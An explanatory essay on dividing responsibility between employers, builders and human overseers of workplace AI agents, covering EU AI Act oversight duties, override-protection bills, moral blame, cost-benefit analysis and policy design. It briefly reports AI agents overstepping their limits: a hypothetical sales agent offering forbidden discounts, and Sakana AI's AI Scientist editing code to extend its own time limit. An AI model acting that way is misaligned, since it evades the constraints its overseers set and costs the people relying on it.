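When a firm audits a UK company's accounts, a senior auditor signs the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. The signature shows readers who was in charge of the audit and lets the regulator know whom to question. Under the Companies Act 2006, however, signing doesn't expose the auditor to any civil liability they wouldn't otherwise have had.

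## Do laws that require human oversight protect the overseer?

The EU's AI Act will require employers to train and support the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, which may help those people indirectly. But these duties don't start until December 2027, and they won't cover most office email. A few laws and bills go further and forbid employers from punishing workers who override AI. California's legislature passed such a bill for health care workers in 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

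### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 applies to the builder, which the Act calls the *provider*. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that marks this year's amendments, lists what the design must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

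- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

This list resembles Passi and Singh's four conditions for effective oversight. Control is the weakest match, because nothing on the list lets the overseer change the system's setup before it acts.

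Article 26 requires the deployer, usually the employer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and keep any logs it controls, generally for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. A written warning from the overseer could give the employer reason to think this.

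Neither article mentions the overseer's time. An overseer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough hours to do the job, but the employer could reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists available time among the organisational factors that make oversight effective, which supports the overseer's reading. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on deployers' duties, which may settle the question.

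Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Systems already in use when the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

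### Why most office email isn't high-risk

According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), Annex III covers AI in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Writing to customers about orders isn't on the list, so the account manager's agent isn't high-risk, even if it offers unauthorised discounts. Using AI for most office reports and code isn't high-risk either.

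Whether software is high-risk depends on what people use it for. Suppose the firm's HR manager uses the same agent to rank 120 applicants for a sales job and has an hour to approve the ranking. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even if a human makes the final decision. The HR manager's approval therefore wouldn't take the agent out of the high-risk category.

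Providers can't easily avoid the high-risk category with a disclaimer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. A firm that adapts an ordinary office agent for hiring may also take on the provider's duties.

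Article 4 contains one duty that does cover ordinary office agents. Every provider and deployer must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use the systems. Until July 2026 they had to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate, but the amended article doesn't require them to guarantee any individual's level of literacy. An account manager in the EU could cite Article 4 if she had received no training at all, but it would probably give her little help if she had received an hour's introduction.

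### Could an overseer rely on these duties?

The AI Act doesn't give overseers an explicit right to claim training, time or compensation from their employer. Its penalties apply to "operators", which includes providers and deployers but wouldn't normally include an employee following instructions. A regulator could fine the firm for not training the HR manager, but shouldn't fine the HR manager for approving a bad ranking.

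The duties could still matter in an employment dispute. If the firm dismissed the HR manager for approving a discriminatory ranking, its failure to provide training or authority would be relevant to whether the dismissal was fair, at least in countries that require a fair reason. In Germany, that failure might also reduce the manager's share of any loss. The duties don't apply yet, so courts haven't tested these arguments.

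An implicit overseer has an extra problem, because Article 14 refers to people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and nobody has assigned it to them. For a high-risk system, however, the missing assignment should count against the employer. The firm either assigned oversight to the HR manager, and owed them training and authority, or assigned nobody and broke Article 26. Gaube and colleagues likewise write that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that organisations must designate and train people for it.

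An overseer could also complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, a remedy listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). A complaint wouldn't by itself get anyone their job back, but EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act. An overseer who reports that the firm has provided no training is therefore in a stronger position than one who only misses a target because they checked carefully.

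If a rejected applicant sued the HR manager personally, the manager could use the firm's breach to argue that they had taken as much care as anyone could with no training and 30 seconds per applicant. The applicant could use the same breach to argue that the firm was at fault, without proving that the manager was careless. But if the firm had provided training, authority and plenty of time, a manager who approved a plainly discriminatory ranking would have much less of an excuse.

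### Oversight doesn't transfer accountability

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the controller is responsible for following the law's main principles and must be able to show that it does. An organisation can't hand this responsibility to an employee by asking them to approve an agent's actions.

Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented lending company. Its agent proposes actions such as freezing customers' accounts, and one person reviews about 300 proposals a day, which allows about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day with no breaks. The agent guesses customers' sex from their names, and an audit finds that it proposes harsher treatment for customers it guesses are women, even when their repayment risk is the same. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that the company remains accountable for the frozen accounts, and that the reviewer's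 approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight. They would change what the agent bases its proposals on instead of relying on the reviewer to catch the bias.

This helps the account manager only in some cases. If the agent emailed a client's file to the wrong customer, the firm would have to answer to the data protection authority, even if the manager had approved the message. An unauthorised discount isn't normally a data protection matter. The GDPR also doesn't stop the firm from disciplining the manager, or the customer from demanding an explanation.

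Darapaneni and colleagues add that "no court has yet apportioned responsibility" between an agent's principal (here, the organisation that delegated the task) and its reviewer. This may well be true of civil claims over an agent that acted on its own, but it is too broad if it covers all AI output. The judges in *Leiske* and the Kansas case both decided who should bear the blame for AI errors in a brief, though they were imposing professional penalties, and in each case a lawyer had prompted a chatbot or search tool directly.

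An English court that had to divide the responsibility could treat an untrained reviewer much like the poorly supervised doctor in *Jones v Manchester Corporation*, who had to pay only part of the loss.

### Laws that protect people who override AI

The EU's Platform Work Directive directly protects some overseers. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery platforms. These companies must have qualified staff monitor their automated systems, and those staff "enjoy special protection from adverse treatment", according to Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2831*).

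California's AB 2575 would have protected workers who provide direct patient care and use clinical decision support, software that helps with decisions such as diagnosis and treatment. Under an early version described in the California Legislature's analysis, these workers could override the software when they judged this appropriate for the patient. Employers could not retaliate "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," the software's output, and workers could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

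Protecting reliance comes close to barring discipline for the AI's errors, because it would have covered a nurse who followed a wrong recommendation in good faith. The word "solely" would still have allowed discipline of a nurse who had also ignored obvious symptoms. A later version, published in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, narrowed the right to override by requiring the worker to judge that an override was necessary to meet the applicable standard of care or to comply with the law.

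The bill would also have barred defendants from arguing that a health worker's failure to override the AI was a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. AB 316 already stops a hospital from blaming the software's autonomy, but without AB 2575 the hospital can still argue that a nurse should have stopped the software.

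National Nurses United, a union that backed AB 2575, wanted to stop AI companies and hospitals from scapegoating the worker who used the tool. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) argued that hospitals use AI only to assist professionals, not to make care decisions. If that is right, the professional makes every care decision and could be blamed for the bad ones, as the union feared.

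The hospitals' stronger argument was that workers can be wrong too. For example, a nurse might dismiss a correct warning about a serious infection. The California Hospital Association objected in its *Bill Tracker* that the bill would have stopped a hospital from taking action against a worker who overrode the software "even when a patient is harmed". The reference to the standard of care partly answers this, but the test still depended on the worker's own judgment. Both houses passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026).

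The Right to Override Act, a US federal bill, would protect health workers, including clinicians who aren't employees, from materially adverse employment actions for overriding or challenging AI recommendations, according to Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act*. The Senate sent the bill to committee in October 2025, and ModernAction's *Right to Override Act* lists no scheduled vote. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

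Other laws require a human reviewer without necessarily protecting that person. From 1 January 2027, health insurers in Georgia can't use AI to issue an adverse decision, such as refusing to cover a treatment, unless a licensed health care provider reviews and approves it, according to Holland & Knight (2026). This should help patients, but requiring approval doesn't by itself stop an insurer from replacing a reviewer who refuses to approve too many decisions.

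Unions can also negotiate protection. The Hollywood writers' 2023 agreement barred studios from requiring writers to use AI, which protects a writer who refuses the tool but not one who uses it and misses an error. Ordinary clauses that require just cause for discipline may help the writer who misses an error, as the union agreement helped the Canadian steel mill operator.

The account manager wouldn't benefit from any of the health care or platform laws. Even a general right to override AI would be of little use to someone whose agent sends emails before they can read them. They would also need the right to switch off automatic sending.

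### Do oversight duties create people to blame?

Critics can point to the AI Act's rule on using AI to identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. The police or other deployer generally can't act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it, and the system must be able to log who they were. If the match is wrong, an investigator will be able to identify those two people before anyone has examined the software. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, and Darapaneni and colleagues describe the reviewer of 300 proposals a day as a moral crumple zone.

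But the same rule requires those two people to have the necessary competence, training and authority. If they lacked any of these when they made a mistake, they could argue that the deployer had already broken the law. The account manager can't argue this, although everyone expects them to check the agent's emails. Removing oversight duties from the law wouldn't stop customers and bosses from blaming the person whose name is on the message.

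Written duties seem better for overseers than unwritten expectations, provided the employer can't satisfy them too easily. An HR manager might have a training certificate but only 30 seconds to review each applicant. If courts and regulators treated a short course as enough for Article 26, the certificate might mainly protect the firm, as the training did in *Leiske*.

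## Where should personal responsibility end and the employer's begin?

Most of the responsibility for the unauthorised discount should fall on the firm. It could have blocked such offers with a $5,000 change to its software, while the account manager would have had to read messages for six hours a day to catch them, and would probably still have missed some. More of the responsibility should fall on the manager when only they could have known that an offer was wrong.

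### Four positions

Companies that build agents tend to hold that the sender is responsible for everything sent. OpenAI supported this view when it announced its agent mode. In the passage that Passi and Singh reproduce, the company says the software asks permission before doing anything consequential and the user can interrupt it at any point. There are better arguments for holding the sender responsible. The rule is easy to apply, the recipient relied on the sender's name, and the sender may earn commission on the order. Wiles and colleagues also cite older research in which people examined information more carefully when they expected someone to evaluate their judgment.

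Wiles would give each agent one owner. "Every agent is owned by a person," Wiles told Dunham, and the company should hold that person responsible if the agent does something wrong. The owner needn't be the person whose name is on the email. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) recommends that small and medium-sized companies give each agent an owner and a one-page charter that lists what the agent may and may not do and how to shut it down. It also advises against having an agent work permanently under a human identity. Following that advice would take the account manager's name off the emails. The natural owner in the example is whoever configured the agent, perhaps the head of sales.

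Passi and Singh put the responsibility on deployers and builders because those companies decide whether anyone can oversee the agent. They object to making users responsible for supervising "systems that were not designed to be overseen". An employer that assigns oversight should provide time and training for it, and should decide in advance who can halt the agent or revoke its access. Builders should let people click on part of an output to see the steps that produced it.

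Responsibility can also be graded by control, knowledge and fault. Lapointe's test for discipline roughly does this, as do the German rules on what an employee owes. *Acting with AI* (2026) gives a causal argument. If a user asks an AI model to draft an email and then decides whether to send it, the causal chain from the user to the email is short and clear. If an agent searches for flights, compares prices and pays by itself, the chain is long, and both the user and the developer may be unable to follow it. An account manager who approved the discount email would therefore bear more responsibility than one whose agent sent it automatically.

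### Blaming people for what they couldn't prevent

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing. The account manager met neither condition when the discount email went out.

People can meet both conditions before the harm occurs, though. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of a crash, but we blame the driver for getting into the car. Likewise, an account manager who switched on automatic sending after seeing the agent offer forbidden discounts can't escape blame for a later one by saying they never saw it. If the boss switched it on, the same reasoning puts the blame on the boss.

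The sender rule applies regardless of who made that choice. Naming an owner is fairer, as long as the owner can change the settings. But if the head of sales owns an agent that sends 2,400 emails a day for 20 account managers, nobody can read them all. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Kolt (2026), who applies the law and economics of agency to AI, argues that monitoring might not work for agents that operate at such speed and scale. An owner's main duty should therefore be to set good limits, which one person can do for all 20 account managers. If a company names a junior employee who has no access to the settings as the owner, it has only decided in advance who will be the moral crumple zone and take the blame for the agent's mistakes.

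Blame also depends on luck. Suppose two account managers switch on automatic sending and never open the sent folder. Both agents offer a forbidden discount, but one customer accepts and the other ignores the email. The managers behaved identically, yet only one has cost the firm $8,000, and most bosses would be angrier with that one. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous in the 1970s, and disagree about whether it should affect how much blame a person deserves.

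Workplace discipline is better based on an employee's conduct than on the outcome. A loss is a sensible reason to investigate, because a firm can't examine everything its employees do. But the penalty should depend on what the investigation finds, and if it finds that the other manager did the same thing, both should get the same warning. A sender rule that penalises people whenever a customer accepts a bad offer punishes them partly for what the customer did.

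### Answering for an error without being to blame

If we blame only people who had control and knowledge, we may have nobody to blame for some errors. Blaming the agent doesn't help, because someone at the company still has to explain the error to the customer. Krass describes an organisation that named its agent Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin made them. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that accountability requires an understanding of how one's actions affect others, and that practices such as progressive discipline transfer poorly to agents.

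In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a way to keep someone answerable without blaming them unfairly. Their example is the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Over a week, the agent turns down many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier booking. But most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader could approve each refusal individually and still miss this problem.

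Baum and colleagues think the leader should do much of the oversight before the agent acts. The leader writes down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh (such as a commitment to teaching), and when it must ask a human. Later, the leader reviews what the agent did, looks for patterns, and revises the instructions.

If a student loses out anyway, whether the instructions and later inspections were good enough for someone in the leader's role matters much more to Baum and colleagues than whether the leader could have foreseen one particular refusal. They also separate *answerability*, the duty to give an explanation, from blame. The leader owes the student an explanation even if the instructions were reasonable. The leader might justify the refusals, or admit that the refusals were wrong but plead ignorance that nobody could fairly have expected a leader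 to overcome. Blame is appropriate only if both replies fail.

This answerability is *strict*, meaning it doesn't depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, and nobody has that opportunity with an unforeseeable harm. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the leader had an earlier opportunity, when taking precautions against harms of that type.

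The reply is convincing for a leader who wrote the agent's instructions, but not for an account manager who had no say in them. In that case, the earlier opportunity to take precautions belonged to whoever set up the agent without the firm's discount rules. Baum and colleagues recognise that an employer's policies can limit what a person is able to tell an agent, but they confine their account to a single person in charge and leave out institutions. Applying their argument to the firm is therefore a further step, but a fairly small one, because the firm had the chance to take precautions and so owes the explanation.

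Writing instructions in advance is also difficult. The biologists Passi and Singh observed argued over how much of their method to put into an agent's instructions. With too little, the agent had to guess, but spelling out every detail would have taken so much work that there was no point in delegating the task. A firm can easily write down a ban on discounts, but explaining when a loyal customer deserves an exception is much harder.

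The account manager may still owe the customer a phone call to apologise. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own, and thought we would doubt a driver who felt no worse about it than a bystander. We might have similar doubts about an account manager who shrugged off a good customer's confusion. But owing an apology doesn't mean the account manager should accept a disciplinary warning or pay the firm $8,000.

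Several parties can owe an explanation at once. Baum and colleagues write that "responsibility is not a pie," so one party's duty to explain doesn't reduce another's. If the firm had set a working discount limit and the software had ignored it, the firm and the software's builder would each owe a full account of what went wrong.

Liability does have to be divided, but dividing it by degree of fault can leave the victim without full compensation. Nguyen and colleagues taught their mock jurors a rule called *proportionate liability*, under which each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, the company providing the AI is 30% at fault, and the user is 70% at fault but has no money. The victim gets $30,000. It would be fairer for the employer to be liable to outsiders for the whole loss its agent causes, and to sort out individual fault internally.

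### Who becomes careless?

Each of these rules gives somebody a reason to be less careful. If the sender bears the blame, the boss gets 120 emails a day and has less reason to worry about their contents. If the firm always bears the cost, employees may care less. They would still face discipline for carelessness and complaints from their own customers.

Employers' incentives probably matter more, because employers choose the settings. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the argument that liability gives AI companies a financial reason to find risks and build protections before anyone gets hurt. The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to spend $5,000 on blocking discounts.

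Naming one owner could make everyone else complacent. If the head of sales owns the agent, an account manager who notices an odd offer might decide it is somebody else's responsibility. To reduce this risk, Wiles and colleagues would combine ownership with minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions. Their experiment didn't test whether naming an owner improves checking.

Penalizing the sender helps only if it leads to better checking. In the model by Huang and colleagues, giving every worker the same extra reward for success improves results more with some workers than with others. Workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy also delegate too much to it. A manager who wrongly believes that the agent applies the discount rules correctly may see no reason to check, whatever the penalty.

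### What would it have cost to prevent the discount?

Suppose the agent makes four unauthorised offers a year and the customers would otherwise have paid full price. The firm loses $32,000. If the account manager's time costs $40 an hour, six hours of checking on each of 220 working days costs:

6 × $40 × 220 = $52,800

That work would save about $13,100 at the 41% catch rate from Wiles's experiment. Even a manager who caught every discount would save only $32,000.

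The table adds the cost of each precaution to the losses it fails to prevent. It includes a cheaper precaution, a ten-minute daily search of the sent folder for words like "discount", which is assumed to catch half of the offers before the customer accepts.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Manager reads every message before it goes out | $52,800 | $18,900 | $71,700 |
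| Manager searches the sent folder for ten minutes a day | $1,500 | $16,000 | $17,500 |
| Firm's software blocks unauthorised discounts | $5,000 | Close to $0 | Just over $5,000 |

Reading everything costs the firm more than twice as much as doing nothing. This comparison slightly understates the value of reading, which also catches other errors. At a 1% error rate, the manager would catch roughly 107 of these a year. Each catch would have to be worth about $370 to make up the difference between the cost of reading and the discounts it prevents. A wrong delivery date might cost that much, but few spelling mistakes would.

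The $5,000 is also an assumption, and a crude block might stop discounts that the firm allows. The block would need to work outside the agent, for example in the software that issues quotes. Adding "never offer discounts" to a sales agent's instructions costs almost nothing, but it is less dependable. Passi and Singh describe a test by the company Sakana AI of its AI Scientist, an agent that runs research experiments. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

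### The Hand formula

US lawyers often use a similar comparison to explain negligence. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge owner's employee, who was supposed to look after it, had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent when:

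B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. A precaution rarely removes the whole risk, so it is more accurate to compare B with the expected loss the precaution would prevent.

Reading every message costs $52,800 and prevents about $13,100 in losses from discounts, so on these figures the account manager wasn't negligent in failing to read them all. The block costs $5,000 and prevents nearly $32,000 in losses, so the firm was negligent in leaving it out.

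Skipping the ten-minute search is harder for the manager to defend, because the search costs $1,500 and prevents $16,000 in losses. A manager who knew that the agent had been offering discounts, and who had ten minutes to spare, was arguably careless not to look. Under the formula, both the firm and the manager can therefore be at fault. Without any warning sign, however, the manager had little reason to search for that particular word.

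The formula also leaves out who is free to take the precaution. An account manager can find ten minutes, but can't decide to spend $52,800 of the firm's paid time on reading emails. Hand made some allowance for this kind of limit by accepting that a barge's attendant has to go ashore sometimes. He faulted the absence because it fell in working hours, when the harbour was busy. The barge's owner had to bear part of the loss.

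### The cheapest cost avoider

Another approach puts the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, even if they weren't careless. Economists call this party the *cheapest cost avoider*, or the "least cost avoider" in an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In the example, this is the firm. The manager's search costs less than the block, but it leaves $16,000 of losses, so the block is cheaper overall.

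Writers disagree about whether the idea assigns responsibility to developers or to the companies that use their products. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that developers are generally in the best position to prevent harm, because they choose the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices. The Cato Institute article on breaches of securities law argues that a financial firm using a general-purpose model is far more likely than the developer to be able to manage those risks, partly because it may have its own compliance team.

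These arguments apply to different errors. A builder can't know that a particular firm forbids a 10% discount. But suppose the product has no setting for price limits, and the builder could add one for $500,000. Spread across 1,000 firms, that is $500 each, a tenth of what each would pay to build its own safeguard. The builder is then the cheapest cost avoider for the missing setting, and each firm is responsible for entering its own limits.

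The firm could have blocked all discounts without predicting which customer would receive one, so it has a weak defense in saying that nobody could have predicted what the agent would offer. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reports that many scholars consider AI too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules. Whatever its merits for stranger accidents, that view has little force here.

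### If only the account manager could have known

Now suppose the firm allows the agent to offer 10% off when that might win an order. One morning the customer tells the account manager by phone that they will pay the full $80,000. The manager doesn't record the call. That afternoon the agent offers the customer 10% off, and the customer accepts.

The firm again loses $8,000, but this time the block would not have stopped the offer, because the discount was within the rules. Neither the boss nor the builder knew about the call. The manager could have recorded it in perhaps two minutes, or about $1.33 of paid time. If there was a one in ten chance that the agent would otherwise make an offer, the expected loss was $800. The Hand formula and the cheapest cost avoider test now both favor holding the manager responsible, and the manager also had the knowledge and control that blame requires.

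The firm could fairly talk to the manager about recording calls, and give a warning if the manager had forgotten several times before. Making the manager repay the $8,000 would still be harsh. Anyone who makes hundreds of calls a year will eventually forget to record one, and the firm can spread the loss over all its orders much more easily than one employee can absorb it.

The manager's share of the blame also depends on how the firm set up the agent. If the agent doesn't read call notes, writing one would not have stopped the offer, though the manager may have had another way to stop it. If the agent does read them but nobody told the manager, the manager had no reason to think that spending two minutes on a note would prevent an $8,000 mistake. In either case, the firm could have prevented the loss most cheaply, by connecting the notes to the agent or by telling staff that they were connected.

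## What should a workplace policy say?

A good workplace policy limits what an agent can do and gives the people who check its work enough time and authority. Nearly all existing policies make a human responsible for AI's work, but few state what the organisation owes that person in return.

### How existing policies divide responsibility

LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building programming languages, lets contributors use any AI tool. They must read everything the tool produces before asking anyone else to review it, and be able to answer questions about it. Under the policy, the contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable". The project adopted the rule in January, according to Rudra's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* (2026). The rule's main purpose is to protect volunteer reviewers from changes that take more time to review than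 they are worth.

The Linux kernel project's *AI Coding Assistants* sets a similar rule for contributions to the core of the Linux operating system. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the right to submit the code, and that human takes full responsibility for the contribution. An AI assistant must never send anything itself and must state plainly what it could not build or test. The scientific journal *Nature* likewise announced in January 2023 that it would not accept an AI model as an author, because authorship carries accountability that software can't take on.

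These rules are strict, but the people they cover have a lot of control over what they submit. A volunteer programmer picks the tool, decides when the work is ready and can submit one change instead of 120. LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, with one exception so far for a bot that maintains build files. If an employer copied the words "fully accountable" into its staff handbook but left the account manager's agent on automatic sending, the account manager would be accountable without having the control that makes the rule fair.

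IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance, not law, spreads responsibility more widely. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams test and monitor the agents, and security staff set basic protections. Users attend training, follow the policy and report problems. The organisation and the people who oversee its agents remain accountable.

The framework describes how PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and human oversight of the system. A technical team builds the system and handles changes to the underlying model. Users check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it, but PwC doesn't specify how much time they get to do this.

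| Policy | What the person answers for | What the organisation answers for | Can AI act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Everything they submit | Reviewing submissions and dealing with violations | No, apart from one approved bot |
| Linux kernel | Everything they submit, including its licensing | Little beyond the normal review | It can't submit anything |
| *Nature* | The whole paper | Not covered | It can't be an author |
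| IMDA | Following the policy, training and reporting problems | Limits, testing, monitoring and training | Yes, for less risky actions |
| PwC Singapore | Checking drafts before use | Appropriate use, design and monitoring | It drafts, and people approve |

PwC's division of tasks is the best model for an office because it gives each one to someone who can do it. But it covers drafts that people read before using them, so it needs further provisions for an agent that sends its own emails.

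### Decide what the agent may do alone

IMDA treats sending communications as irreversible, like making payments or permanently deleting data, and recommends human approval for such actions. If the firm required approval for every email, the account manager would get 120 prompts a day and would probably stop reading them closely long before the last one. A better policy sorts messages by how much they could harm the firm.

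According to a case study IMDA published, Dayos, a company that sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review it. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

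The sales agent might confirm delivery dates without approval, ask the manager before quoting a price and never offer a forbidden discount. If one message in twenty quotes a price, the manager gets six requests a day, which take 18 minutes at three minutes each. But a wrong delivery date would go out unread. Koch and Wellbrock are more cautious and list legal commitments among the tasks that small and medium-sized companies shouldn't give their first agents.

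This sorting won't work if the agent decides for itself which messages need approval. IMDA prefers technical limits to written instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". Separate software could hold back any message that contains a price or a percentage.

Whoever sets up an agent should have to write down both its goal and what it must not do. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes an experiment led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine to report for them, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they only moved a dial between accuracy and profit, 12% did so in one study and 16% in another. The stakes were a few cents, and a head of sales who sets a goal may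 not want the agent to break any rules. But a manager who never has to write down an agent's limits can more easily ignore how it might win orders.

### Name an owner who can stop it

In the example, the owner would be the head of sales. Koch and Wellbrock also recommend a technical owner, which makes sense here because the head of sales knows the discount rules but may not know how to cut off an agent's access to 20 mailboxes. The policy should also name a deputy, since the agent may keep sending emails while the owner is on holiday.

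The account manager needs the power to pause the agent's use of their mailbox. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets the people supervising a system halt all of it, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a wider problem. A false alarm from one account manager could cost 20 colleagues a morning's sales, so a firm might instead require the account manager to call the owner before stopping the whole system.

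A policy may assign ownership that exists only on paper. People Managing People suggests testing this by asking how often someone has formally overruled the system in the past six months, and what happened to that person afterwards.

### Count checking as work

Passi and Singh want employers to provide time for oversight. Employers could do this by following the EDPS checklist, which calls for a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks for people while they oversee a system.

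An employer can cap the number of messages each person checks, or have them check a sample. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. The account manager would read 12 emails a day, which takes 36 minutes. If the agent makes *n* forbidden offers, the chance that at least one appears in a random 10% sample is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

With four offers a year, the chance is about 34%. With one offer every working day, it reaches 88% after 20 days. Sampling is therefore a good way to find mistakes an agent keeps making, but it is unlikely to stop a rare one before it reaches a customer.

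The policy should state the hours allotted for checking and reduce the sales target to match. Otherwise, the manager will probably use the allotted 36 minutes to catch up on other work.

### Identify the agent

An agent should have its own account, for the reasons set out earlier. IMDA recommends linking that account to a person or department and recording whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. It also advises against letting users give an agent more access than they have themselves. That limit wouldn't have stopped the discount, because the account manager's mailbox can send any offer.

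The firm also has to decide what to tell customers about its use of AI. LLVM asks contributors to label work with substantial AI content so that reviewers know, and a version of the Linux kernel's guidance sets out an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and model. A sales email could include the lines "Our AI sales agent wrote this message. Prices are final only after your account manager confirms them." The second sentence would give customers notice of the agent's limits, making an unauthorised discount less likely to bind the firm. A vague warning that AI can make mistakes mostly leaves customers to check the message themselves.

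The label shouldn't give the agent a human name or a job title. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) report in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was presented as an employee. The figure appears to come from the small subgroup in Wiles's experiment, so the evidence is thin, but leaving out the job title has no downside.

### Keep records that employees can see

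A policy should let employees see the records of anything an agent sent under their name, because the employer usually holds the logs. The employer may also need access to logs held by the vendor, and Passi and Singh recommend making access to incident logs a condition of buying an agent.

Companies usually record the final decision but not whether anyone disagreed with the AI, according to an enterprise architect quoted by People Managing People. A better record includes what the person saw, why they rejected the AI's output and what happened next.

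Such records are easy to misread. IMDA warns that a low override rate or very quick approvals may be signs of rubber-stamping, but people also rarely override a good system. In Spain, an outside audit found that police officers followed a domestic violence risk tool's recommendation 95% of the time, which could mean that the tool was good or that the officers had stopped judging for themselves. If an employer sets a target for overrides, staff can meet it by rejecting good drafts. The employer would learn more by planting a few harmless errors and counting how many of them staff catch.

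### Let people override the agent

A formal right to override isn't enough. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and nobody had explained when a change was justified. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they attracted attention from their superiors, according to People Managing People's account of an EDPS paper.

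The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later turns out to be right. A policy should therefore protect employees who override a system in good faith, even when they turn out to be mistaken. This protection is easier to defend in sales than in a hospital, because if an account manager wrongly holds back an email, the customer normally just gets it a few hours late.

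An employee's right to override an agent should include the right to refuse to let it send messages under their name. An employee whom software has selected as the "fallback sender" should be able to opt out. If the employer can't do without that person's mailbox, it should move the agent to a separate account.

Employers have their own reasons to decide who may overrule an agent. In an IBM Institute for Business Value survey, 68% of executives said that unclear decision rights and escalation routes had slowed AI adoption.

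### Protect people who followed the procedure

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people from penalty if they followed a stated procedure. Lapointe's test for discipline comes close to one, but it does not promise immunity to employees who followed the policy. Lapointe adds in Canadian HR Reporter that the policy should say what to do and what to document when something goes wrong.

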